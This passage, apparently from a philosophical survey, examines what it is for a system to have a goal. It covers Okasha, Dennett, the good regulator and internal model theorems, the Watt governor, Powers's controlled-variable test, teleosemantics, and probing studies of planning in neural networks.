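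They also argue that a goal can guide behaviour even when nobody can reach it. One example is a musician who trains for years in the hope of playing at a concert hall that has since been demolished. This seems a poor example of a goal without representation, because it is hard to say how the training is directed at that hall, rather than at any other hall or at playing well, unless the musician has the hall in mind.

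### Goals as inner representations

Okasha begins by doubting that goal-directed processes have much in common. Mayr and Nagel both assumed that these processes form a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not people notice it, as gold does. The supposed members include the development of an embryo, the regulation of body temperature, the migration of salmon and a person writing an article. But knowing how an injured salamander regrows a limb doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched.

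Okasha gives two reasons why behaviour cannot be what unites them. The first is that behaviour leaves open what the goal is. A salmon swimming up a river is getting closer to its home stream, but it may also be getting closer to cooler water and to the mountains. If the stream has dried up, the salmon will never reach it, so we can't learn the goal from where it arrives. Okasha thinks it better to look for causes inside the animal than to ask what it would do in other circumstances.

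The second reason is that people are often neither persistent nor plastic. Someone who sits down to write an article, produces one paragraph and then goes for a swim was still pursuing a goal while writing. Okasha thinks that theorists count such behaviour as goal-directed because it comes from a conscious representation of the goal, rather than because it closely resembles the regulation of body temperature.

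If goal-directed processes are a natural kind, they must share something internal. With Mayr's genetic program ruled out, Okasha's best remaining candidate is an inner representation of the goal, but this may not cover every case. A tadpole's development would qualify only if some state of its genome represented the adult frog. Philosophers have defended the claim that genes represent such outcomes, but it is more controversial than the claim that brains represent things.

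Defenders of the feedback account can answer that the cases have more in common than Okasha allows. Engineers understood integral control before anyone found it in *E. coli*, and their theory helped explain how the bacterium adapts so exactly. Researchers thus learned something about the bacterium from engineered systems, as we would expect if both belong to a natural kind. This kind would include thermostats and bacteria, but probably not the person who gave up after one paragraph.

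### The devaluation test

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson developed a way to tell from an animal's behaviour whether it is acting for an outcome or from habit. In a standard version of the test, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter later feeds them the same pellets away from the lever and makes them ill, until they no longer want the pellets. The rats then return to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

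The lever has to be empty during the test because, if pellets still arrived, the rats could gradually learn to stop pressing from the unpleasant result of each press. Without pellets, a rat that presses less from the beginning must be using what it learned earlier, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets make it ill. Rats with little training do press less, but after long training rats often press about as much as before, and Dickinson classifies their pressing as habit. People also act from habit, as when a student who knows that today's lecture is cancelled finds herself walking to the lecture hall anyway.

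Dickinson also requires the animal to be sensitive to the causal relation between its action and the outcome. If food that used to follow one action starts to follow another, the animal must be able to learn this. Dickinson thinks rats pass both tests. Okasha finds the causal requirement too strict, because an animal could act on states like beliefs and desires without being able to work out what would happen if it did something else.

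Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain what the devaluation test detects. They treat a goal as a representation that can combine with other representations to guide behaviour. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can combine the two goals, and will then lengthen practice runs gradually. If they learn that regular stretching prevents injuries, they will start to stretch. Abel and Ho suggest that this ability to combine with knowledge about the world may be the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. The rat that stops pressing has this ability, because it combined two things it learned on separate occasions.

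Another of their examples shows why the goal has to be separate from the behaviour. A rat wants to reach a large piece of cheese and can collect a small blue piece on the way or, on another occasion, a small pink piece. Each goal has its own best route. If the rat then wants all three pieces, averaging the two routes might take it straight to the large piece and past both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route. An animal that had learned only the two routes couldn't do this, because it would have no separate goals to combine.

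A thermostat cannot combine its set point with other knowledge. Turning the dial changes the set point, but information about open windows or the price of fuel will not change how the thermostat responds to a cold room. *E. coli* will climb a gradient of a chemical that it cannot digest. If a goal must be able to combine with other knowledge, neither of them has one. Abel and Ho do not go this far, and say that their account of goals as compositional and as controlling rational behaviour does not give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a goal.

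Selection theorists have a good answer about the habitual rat. The rat learned to press the lever because pressing brought food, so on Garson's theory the pressing has the function of getting food, even on a day when the rat would refuse the pellets. The devaluation test shows that the habit no longer depends on what the rat wants now, but the habit could still have that function.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, make a more general reply. They distinguish being goal-directed from having a goal, and use blood clotting, which involves nothing like a belief or a desire, to show how something could be goal-directed without having a goal. Clotting starts when platelets, small cell fragments in the blood, become active. They respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein to which an injury exposes them, rather than detecting the injury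 itself. Clotting has to start and stop at the right times. When it goes wrong, an unneeded clot can block an artery, or someone can bleed to death because no clot forms.

Hill and colleagues also warn that defining goal-directedness by its cause would prejudge questions that biologists should answer. Birds might build nests by following a few simple rules, or they might rely on memory and learning. Researchers can investigate which it is because they can recognise nest-building as goal-directed before they know the answer.

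This is a good reason not to require representation at the start of an investigation. It does not refute Okasha, who could accept that we recognise the examples first and look for what they share afterwards, but who worries that they might share nothing.

### Goals and the observer

Daniel Dennett thinks there is no sharp distinction between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them. He describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use physics, for example to predict how far a thermostat's metal strip will bend. From the design stance, we assume that the thermostat will do what its makers designed it to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. We could say that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" it is colder, but this adds little to what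 we can predict from the design stance. For a chess player, the intentional stance is far more useful than physics, and on Dennett's view there is no further question of whether the player's beliefs and desires are real.

Okasha thinks that Dennett may be right that there is no sharp line, but that there are still clear cases on both sides. Crediting the *Portia* spider with a plan would be a mistake, because it would lead biologists away from the simple rule about horizontal lines that the spider actually follows.

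He also proposes what he calls a projectivist alternative to the idea that goal-directed processes are a natural kind. Psychologists have found that people tend, from a young age, to see purposes where there are none. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and an immune system's production of T cells may therefore have nothing in common except that they provoke the same reaction in us. The display looks like something an agent would do with a goal in mind, and the other two look like things an agent designed to achieve a goal. If so, people project goals onto these processes rather than discover them there.

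Even so, Okasha thinks that describing an organism as an agent can be wrong, even when the description is only a metaphor. Evolutionary biologists often explain an animal's traits as if the animal were pursuing survival and reproduction. This works only if the traits have what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that they evolved because they contribute to the same overall end. It fails for ants infected with a certain liver fluke, a parasite that has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. An infected ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. A biologist who treated the infected ant as a single agent with a single goal would not understand its behaviour.

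In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues go further and argue that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to gain reward. They adapt a definition that requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its actions in light of that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before deciding whether a system meets each condition, and that these choices together make up the reference frame.

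The goal we attribute to a proportional thermostat depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The thermostat heats a room at a rate of u = 0.9(s − T), where T is the room's temperature and s is the dial setting. If the boundary includes the device and its dial, s is part of the system, and the goal is the set temperature, say 20 degrees. If the dial is outside, s is an input like T, and the goal is to keep the room near whatever temperature someone selects. If the boundary includes both the dial and the householder who turns it, the goal may be the householder's comfort.

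The source of the action depends on which variables we include in a causal model. We might trace the heating to the switch, the person who set the dial or the cold weather. Whether the thermostat adapts depends on what we count as a change. It adapts if we count changes in its output u, which varies with the temperature, but not if we count only changes in its rule, 0.9(s − T), which stays the same.

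Abel and colleagues think the goal is the most important of these choices, because any system with an output can be described as having one. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output can have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They support this with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. If every outcome has a reward of zero, no action is better than any other, so a reward of zero fits every possible behaviour. To rule it out, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of usefulness.

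Abel and colleagues' argument shows that behaviour does not determine its own description. They call the choice of description arbitrary, but their argument doesn't show that every choice is equally good. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous definition of a reference frame and no formal proof. In physics, speed depends on the reference frame, but exact rules convert a speed in one frame to a speed in another. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency. Some of the disagreements about the thermostat may be about different systems. If one person asks about the device and another asks about the device together with its owner, they can both be right without agency being relative to anything.

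Defenders of feedback can also answer the example of the broken thermostat. In the room from the earlier calculations, a heater stuck at 2 degrees per hour keeps the temperature at exactly 20 when it is 0 degrees outside, just as integral control would. If the temperature outside falls to −10, the room with the stuck heater cools to 10, while integral control brings the room back to 20. An observer may describe both heaters as aiming at 20, but only the one under integral control corrects for the weather, however the two are described.

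Self-maintenance theorists can use closure to mark where one biological system ends and another begins, as Montévil and Mossio (2015) propose in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. A cell's enzymes belong to the cell because they and its other parts depend on one another, regardless of who is observing. A thermostat has no closure, so we cannot use closure to draw its boundary and have to choose one ourselves. Mossio and Bich could welcome that result, since they do not think a thermostat has a goal of its own.

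Selection theorists can say that which ancestors survived doesn't depend on the observer. Their claims about what those ancestors did that helped them survive are harder to defend, as Dretske's magnetotactic bacterium showed. Okasha thinks that when a trait helps through a chain of effects, singling out one of them as its function is partly a matter of convention.

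## Whether successful control implies an inner model

Feedback, persistence and selection were meant to explain how something can have a goal without representing anything. But Ashby, who built the homeostat, and the engineer Roger Conant famously argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. If they were right, a good thermostat contains a model of the room it heats, and there may be no goal-directedness without representation.

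However, a model of the environment need not represent the goal. A street map shows where the station is, but not that the person holding it wants to catch a train. A proof that every good regulator models its surroundings would not show whether any regulator represents the state it steers towards.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) takes its set-up from Sommerhoff. Disturbances (such as snow at an airport) affect a system (the aircraft and their fuel). A regulator (the control tower) also acts, and the system and the regulator together determine the outcome.

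The room from the earlier calculations makes a small example. Once it settles, it is 10 degrees warmer than the air outside for every degree per hour of heating:

| Outside temperature | Room with heating at 1 °C per hour | Room with heating at 2 °C per hour | Room with heating at 3 °C per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C |
| 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | 40 °C |

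Conant and Ashby measure success by how little the outcome varies. Their measure is entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Suppose the three outside temperatures are equally likely. A heater stuck at setting 2 leaves the room at 10, 20 or 30 degrees equally often, which gives an entropy of about 1.58 bits. A regulator that responds to outside temperatures of −10, 0 and 10 with settings 3, 2 and 1 keeps the room at 20 every time, so the entropy is zero.

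Now suppose that the regulator tosses a coin between 2 and 3 whenever it is −10 outside, and otherwise responds as before. The room is then at 20 with probability 5/6 and at 10 with probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. Choosing 3 every time would bring it back to zero. More generally, moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never lets one state of the system lead to two different outcomes. It could still choose at random between responses that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator gives a single response to each state of the system, so its response is a function of that state:

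R = h(S)

This is the whole theorem. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. They conclude that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently.

The proof establishes much less than that. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, though they say these are all unnecessarily complex. A function can also be constant. In a deep cellar where the weather makes no difference, the best regulator leaves the heater on one setting all year, and that setting still counts as a function of the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that it makes little sense to call such a regulator a model.

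Another problem is that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly. In the example, the regulator reads the outside temperature and looks up a heater setting, so it doesn't have to work out the state. John Wentworth notes that a regulator would count as a model even if it just passed on whatever it received. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) shows that the argument still works if the regulator instead receives data from which it could work out the state. But the best regulator only has to behave as if it first works out the state and then responds to it; it need not actually do so.

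The theorem has even less to do with goals. If the heater also had an "off" setting, a second regulator could respond to the three outside temperatures with 2, 1 and 0, and the room would always be at 10 degrees. The entropy of the room's temperature would again be zero, so both regulators would score equally on Conant and Ashby's measure, even though one keeps the room at 20 degrees and the other at 10. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagined a regulator that minimises entropy by doing nothing, so that the streets are reliably full of garbage. Another replied that "good" here only means good at keeping the outcome regular. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the theorem cannot show that a regulator represents its goal.

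It also fits thermostats badly. A thermostat without an outdoor thermometer relies on what Conant and Ashby call control by error, which they distinguish from control by cause. In their example, a cow's brain can respond to a drop in blood temperature, but in an icy wind its skin senses the cold first, and the cow starts producing more heat before its blood cools. They call control by error primitive, because the regulator can respond only after an error has occurred, and they mainly consider control by cause after that.

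Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator must keep a model. For example, a device might read the weather forecast in the evening, store only a short note, and learn its task the next morning. If the only possible task is deciding whether to protect the pipes from frost, the note need only record the decision. But if the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in the probabilities of the next day's temperatures would change the best action in at least one of them, the device needs a different note for each set of probabilities. If the note should also be as short as possible, it will contain nothing else, so the best note is equivalent to the full probability distribution over the next day's temperatures.

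The information that a regulator stores in Wentworth's theorem deserves to be called a model of the environment. It doesn't represent the goal, because the task comes from outside the regulator. The theorem requires optimal decisions, a need to store as little as possible, information that arrives in stages, and a wide range of possible tasks. A thermostat has only one task, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model inside it.

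### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham developed in the 1970s. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives an informal version. The signals that a controller has to track, and the disturbances it has to cancel, change according to some rule, and a good controller contains a model of that rule.

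The principle explains why the room settled at exactly 20 degrees under integral control but at 18 under proportional control. A controller needs both feedback from the error and a model of the disturbance to remove the shortfall entirely and keep it at zero when the room or the heater changes a little.

In the integral thermostat, this model is very simple. A constant outside temperature follows the rule that it stays as it is. The thermostat's stored value, u, follows the same rule when there is no error. It also depends on which constant temperature it is. Once the room has settled at 20:

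u = 0.1(20 − Ta), so Ta = 20 − 10u

An engineer who read u = 3 could work out that it was −10 outside without looking at a thermometer. Similarly, once *E. coli* has adapted to an attractant, the methylation of its receptors varies with the attractant's concentration.

A controller with this model can fully cancel only a constant disturbance. Suppose the outside temperature falls by 1 degree every hour. To compensate, u has to rise by 0.1 every hour, but it rises only while the room is too cold. If the constant c in the integral controller is 0.1, the room settles 1 degree below its set point for as long as the fall continues. A second integrator, which in effect stores the rate of change, would remove this error. To cancel a daily cycle of warm afternoons and cold nights, the controller would need a component that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

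Wonham also gives an abstract version of the principle, which does not require linear equations but has strong conditions. The whole system must reach a set of target states from any starting point and then stay in them. While the system is in those states, the controller must run by itself, with its next state depending only on its present one. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation for AI researchers, justifies this second condition on the grounds that a controller driven by error receives no signal when there is no error. Finally, the sequence of controller states must distinguish different states of the outside world. Under these conditions, each state of the outside world corresponds to a different state of the controller, and the two change in step.

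Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, think that the second condition excludes many ordinary controllers. For example, a thermostat that keeps a draughty room between 19 and 21 degrees has to respond to gusts even while the room is within that range, so it never runs by itself. They also see little justification for the standard proof's assumption that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Without that assumption, they can still show that the controller has a model, but it is a model of the environment, the controlled process and the controller together.

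Baltieri and colleagues add that a "model" in this sense is a mathematical relation between systems, which an engineer can describe from outside, and need not be a separate mechanism in the controller. The stored value u also matches the outside temperature less well than the formula suggests. If someone opened a window and doubled the rate at which the room loses heat, u would settle at 4 with 0 degrees outside, the same value it would have at −20 with the window shut. So u tracks the heating that the room needs, which depends only partly on the weather.

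The principle comes closest to describing a goal when the target moves. A telescope that follows a star needs something that turns at the same rate as the sky. This models the star's motion, but the controller has the goal of keeping the star in view because it was built to reduce the error. In the thermostat, the model and the set point are separate, since the weather changes u but only the householder changes the set point of 20.

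### The Watt governor

An engineer can infer the weather from u, but this doesn't settle whether u represents the weather for the thermostat. Philosophers have argued over the same question about the weighted arms of the Watt governor.

In 1995 Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that cognition might work without representations. He compared the governor with an imaginary computational one that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the steam valve, move it and start again. The real governor's arms move the valve continuously, without going through these steps. The valve changes the engine's speed, which in turn moves the arms.

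Van Gelder described the arms with an equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gear ratio, l is the length of the arm, g is gravity and r is friction. Once the arms settle at a raised position, cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 38 degrees when they turn at 5 radians per second, and at about 57 degrees at 6 radians per second. The settled angle therefore indicates the engine's speed.

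In a centrifugal governor, the angle of the arms does not correspond to the engine's speed until the arms settle. When a heavy load suddenly slows the engine, the arms take time to fall, so for a moment they are still at the angle for the old speed. Van Gelder also thought that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make the angle a representation. The arms and the engine continuously affect each other, and he argued that an equation describes this better than saying that one stands for the other.

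William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arm angle does represent the engine's speed. The valve cannot respond directly to the flywheel's speed. Engineers added the arms to stand in for the speed in a form the valve's linkage could use.

Bechtel seems to have the better argument. The delay before the arms settle does not count against him, because a slow thermometer still measures temperature. The arms can also be wrong. If the belt that turns them slips, they sink, the valve opens and the engine races. We would naturally say that the arms indicated a low speed when the true speed was high. Van Gelder could still answer that he can predict everything that happens from the equation, with the belt included, without mentioning representation.

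Even if Bechtel is right, the arms represent only the engine's present speed, and no part of the governor represents the desired speed. The desired speed depends on the gearing, the length of the arms and how the linkage connects them to the valve. An engineer can change it by altering any of these, but the governor does not compare the arm angle with a separate signal for the desired speed. So the governor can have a goal that it does not represent, whether or not it represents the engine.

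### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that seem to perform their tasks without a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reconciles these agents with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. It does this by redefining "having a model" to mean that an observer can consistently interpret the agent's inner states as beliefs about its environment.

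Consider a thermostat that senses only whether the room is at 19 degrees or below, or at 20 or above. In each period, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one if it is off. The thermostat then turns the heater on if the room is at 19 or below, and off otherwise. If the room starts at 18 or 19 with the heater on, or at 20 or 21 with it off, the system stays in one of those four combinations. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 18 or 19, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

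These beliefs change in a reasonable way. Someone who knew that the room was at 20 or 21 and that the heater was off would expect it to be at 19 or 20 next. If they then learned that it was at 19 or below, they would conclude that it was at 19. But the thermostat switches to "on", which the observer interprets as "18 or 19". This is less precise but still true, and Virgo and colleagues allow agents to forget information.

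They prove that an observer can do this for any good regulator. Let x be a state of the agent and y a state of its environment. The observer chooses a set G of good combinations (x, y). The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The belief that goes with x is the set of environment states that occur with it in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

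The observer defines the agent's goal in the same way from G:

φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}

Since R lies inside G, the agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. The proof assumes that the agent and environment are deterministic and change in discrete steps, but it does not need the strong conditions of the internal model principle.

Virgo and colleagues define a model so broadly that even a doorstop has one. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief is always that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. They call this a trivial model and do not recommend taking it seriously. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with each clue and affect where the detective looks next. Most agents fall somewhere in between, and Virgo and colleagues say that much remains to be worked out about what makes a model non-trivial.

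Their theorem concerns both the environment and the goal, but the observer interprets both, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Relying on the observer's interpretation also makes it too easy for a state to count as wrong. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat's sensor in a room at 15 degrees, the heater stays off and the belief the observer attributes to the thermostat is false. But if the wind slams a door, the belief attributed to the doorstop is also false. The theorem therefore does not rule out goal-directedness without representation, unless we accept that a doorstop represents the door.

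### Shared information and general competence

Giulio Ruffini defines a model without mentioning an observer's beliefs. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, treats the world and the regulator as computer programs, W and R. The complexity K of anything is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The regulator contains a model of the world if the two programs share information, so that describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately:

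M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

A regulator is good if it makes the world's output simpler than it would have been without the regulator. A list of temperatures that are all 20 is simpler than one that follows every change in the weather. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator reduces the complexity of the output, x. Ruffini proves that:

P((W, R) given x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant. Suppose a regulator saves 20 bits but shares only 5 with the world. The factor 2^(5 − 20) is then about 1 in 33,000. So if a regulator greatly simplifies the output, an explanation in which it shares little information with the world is improbable, unless C is very large.

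Ruffini's argument starts from the assumptions that every extra bit in a program halves its probability, and that the world and the regulator are deterministic and interact only with each other. No algorithm can calculate K exactly, so investigators have to estimate it by compressing data. The conclusion is also probabilistic and does not show that every successful regulator must contain a model.

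Ruffini's definition is also broad. A heater that played back a year of settings prepared to match that year's weather would share a great deal of information with the weather without responding to anything. Ruffini can say that a regulator behaves as if it were minimising the complexity of its output, but this does not capture the householder's goal of a comfortable room, because a room that is always at 35 degrees is as simple as one that is always at 20.

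Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a different kind of theorem in 2025, about agents that can achieve many goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can fully observe these states and get from any one to any other. The agent receives a goal as input, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and must succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They show how to work out the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices.

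Suppose a switch works 70 per cent of the time, and an agent is going to press it 100 times. The agent can choose one of two goals: that the switch works at most k times, or that it works more than k times. The best choice is "more than k" when k is below 70 and "at most k" when k is 70 or above. Someone who offers this choice for different values of k can estimate the probability from the value at which the agent changes its choice, without touching the switch. The estimates become more accurate as the agent gets better and can handle goals with more steps. An agent that only needs to achieve single-step goals does not need an inner model.

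This result is stronger than the good regulator theorem, because the agent's choices contain detailed information about how the environment works. But the method uses only those choices, so it would work equally well on an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and situation. It shows that a model can be recovered from the agent, but not that the agent has a separate part that serves as a model, or that it searches using one. It also tells us little about a thermostat, which has only one goal. As in Wentworth's theorem, the model is of the environment, and the goal comes from outside.

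### Planning inside trained networks

We can look directly inside a neural network for a model or a search. Erik Jenner and colleagues did this in 2024 with Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate procedure that searches through future moves. Jenner's team studied the network alone, which can suggest a move after processing the position once. It had learned from games that the full program played using search, but nobody had programmed the network itself to look ahead.

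Jenner and colleagues gave the chess network Leela puzzles and replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a slightly altered position. Leela's choice of move was often especially sensitive to replacing the activity at the square it would move to on its next turn, after the opponent's reply. They also trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity, and it predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela favoured a single line of play.

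This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move. It is weaker evidence of search, because a network could look ahead along one line of play without comparing several. It also does not show that the network represents winning as its goal.

Thomas Bush and colleagues found more signs of search in 2025, in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which means that its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure, but its architecture let it repeat its internal computation several times before each move.

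Bush and colleagues studied a network that solved box-pushing puzzles, using probes to read its planned route and the direction in which it planned to push each box. These plans developed as the network repeated its computation. By altering the internal activity that encoded a route, they could make the network follow a different one. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before acting, an ability that appeared in training at about the same time as the plans. Its method resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from their target squares at the same time.

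The marked squares are where the boxes have to end up, so here the network seems to represent something close to its goal as well as its environment. Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar finding in 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model. Before it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it represented possible final words. In one example, it was going to end the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed its representation of that word, it wrote a line that ended in "habit". A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time, yet its representation of a possible last word influenced the words before it.

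These networks developed some form of look-ahead or planning without a built-in search procedure. The claim that a network runs on heuristics alone is about what happens inside it, and needs more evidence than the fact that its designers left search out.

That evidence is hard to get, because a probe that detects no plan may have been applied to the wrong part of the network or designed for the wrong form of plan. Even when a probe detects a plan, the network may never use that information, which is why Jenner, Bush and their colleagues also altered the networks' internal activity. A better way to show that search is absent would be to identify the rule a network follows and test it in situations where search would lead to a different choice. Biologists studied the *Portia* spider's detours in much the same way.

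## Which goal a system has when several fit its behaviour

The method that biologists used on *Portia* can also help determine which goal a system has when it is plainly pursuing something but two or more goals fit everything it has done so far.

The behaviour of Larry Wright's plankton fits more than one goal. Their daily movement keeps the light around them steady, but it also brings a benefit associated with that level of light. Wright took this benefit to be oxygen, while Okasha notes that the leading hypothesis is safety from predators.

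Wright allowed the function of a behaviour to be either something that accompanies its goal or a consequence of reaching it. Okasha accepts that function and goal can differ when one merely accompanies the other, but he is less sure that they differ when the function is a consequence of reaching the goal. If reaching the goal brings a benefit, then reaching it was useful too, and we could just as well call that the function. The plankton may be a case of this kind. If dim water protects them because predators cannot see well in it, then staying in dim light helps to produce the benefit rather than just accompanying it.

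### Disturbing the candidates

In Powers's test for the controlled variable, the investigator guesses which variable a system is controlling, disturbs it, and works out how much it should change if the system does nothing. If the variable changes much less than that, the system is probably controlling it. The investigator then checks that the system can sense the variable, because it must detect an error to correct it.

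Powers demonstrated the test with four bars of light side by side on a screen. A computer pushed each bar up and down at random, independently of the others. One handle also moved all four bars, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. The subject picked a bar and held it as steady as possible. Since the handle moved every bar, an observer could not tell from the handle alone which bar the subject had picked.

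If the handle's movements had nothing to do with the disturbance to a particular bar, the two variances would add up:

V(expected) = V(handle) + V(disturbance)

Suppose the handle and the disturbance each contribute a variance of 100 to a bar's position. A bar that the subject is not controlling should then have a variance of about 200. For the chosen bar, the handle cancels the disturbance, so the variance might be only 4. MindReadings, Marken's website, converts this comparison into a score that is near 0 for an uncontrolled variable and near 1 for a controlled one. If we subtract the ratio of actual to expected variance from 1, the chosen bar scores 1 − 4/200 = 0.98. When Powers covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the other bars made no difference.

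The correlation between the handle and a controlled quantity was normally below 0.1, because the subject kept that quantity nearly still. For the other bars it could be as high as 0.8, so someone who looked for the bar that correlated best with the handle would have picked the wrong one. Subjects could also control less obvious things, such as the gap between two bars or whether three of them lay in a straight line. Powers counted 16 quantities that a subject could control, though only one at a time.

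The test can separate two candidates only if some disturbance affects them differently. In one of the demonstrations on MindReadings, a person keeps a rectangle the same "size", and the test is whether they are controlling its area or its perimeter. If the rectangle starts as a square with sides of 6 cm and the computer stretches its height to 9 cm, the person must reduce the width to 4 cm to keep the area at 36 square centimetres, but to 3 cm to keep the perimeter at 24 cm. Those responses are easy to tell apart. If the height changes only to 6.1 cm, the two widths are 5.902 and 5.9 cm, and a person's hand isn't steady enough to show the difference.

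A variable can also pass the test without being the one controlled if something else stays constant. Marken's *Just Following Instructions* describes a demonstration with a target disk and a context disk. The person seems to be controlling the size of the target until the context disk varies, which shows that they are controlling the relationship between the two disks. Marken concludes that instructors cannot assume that people are trying to control what they were told to control.

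Without a test, people are poor at identifying goals. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed volunteers a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen in one loop of a knotted pair of rubber bands. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot, while the person on the right kept pulling it away. None of the 102 volunteers in the first study worked out this goal, and many thought the person was drawing. In an online study, 26 of 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before got it right. Telling people to watch the knot hardly helped, as 5 of the 40 who did so were correct, compared with 4 of the 39 who watched the pen.

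Some of the wrong answers were reasonable. Several volunteers thought the person on the left had to do the opposite of the person on the right, and keeping the knot still does require almost equal and opposite movements. But if one rubber band were stiffer than the other, the movements would have to be unequal, and someone who only mirrored the other person would let the knot drift. The video never showed this, so viewers had little reason to prefer the right answer.

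If plankton moved when a lamp got brighter but not when someone changed the oxygen in the water, the test could show that they control light and ignore oxygen. It would not show why keeping the light constant had been useful to their ancestors.

### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, which it eats, but the frog will also snap at a moving pellet that does it no good. The goal of the snap could be to catch a fly, to get food, or to catch a small dark moving thing. Each description fits the snaps that helped the frog's ancestors survive, so past selection seems to support all three.

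Philosophers usually put the question in terms of what a state in the frog's brain represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that some hope to derive the difference between true and false representations from the difference between performing a function and failing to perform it. A theory of this kind has what *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls an indeterminacy problem when it allows several contents where science and common sense recognise only one. The same problem arises for the goal of the snap, even if nothing in the frog represents that goal.

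On Millikan's account, the frog's signal means food. She distinguishes the part of a system that produces a signal from the part that uses it, which she calls the consumer, and looks to the consumer for the signal's meaning. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call means that the danger is one for which that response would be appropriate. The consumers of the frog's signal include the systems that control its tongue and stomach. In the past, these systems helped frogs survive only when what the frogs caught was food, and it made no difference whether the food was a fly.

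Neander instead bases what a signal represents on the function of the system that produces it. She developed her view mainly from research on toads, whose brains contain cells that respond to worm-like shapes. She thinks these cells represent a small, elongated object moving in the direction of its length, because the toad's visual system has the function of responding to such objects. By the same reasoning, the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving. An object's nutritional value does not make the cells fire, so it is not part of what they detect.

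Snapping spread among frogs because small, dark, moving things triggered it and because those things were food. Millikan and Neander disagree because Neander relies on the first cause and Millikan on the second. If the food had been large and pale, it would not have triggered the snap, and if small, dark, moving things had not been food, snapping at them would not have helped frogs. Neither cause gives any special role to flies, so the everyday answer, that the frog's goal is to catch flies, has the least support.

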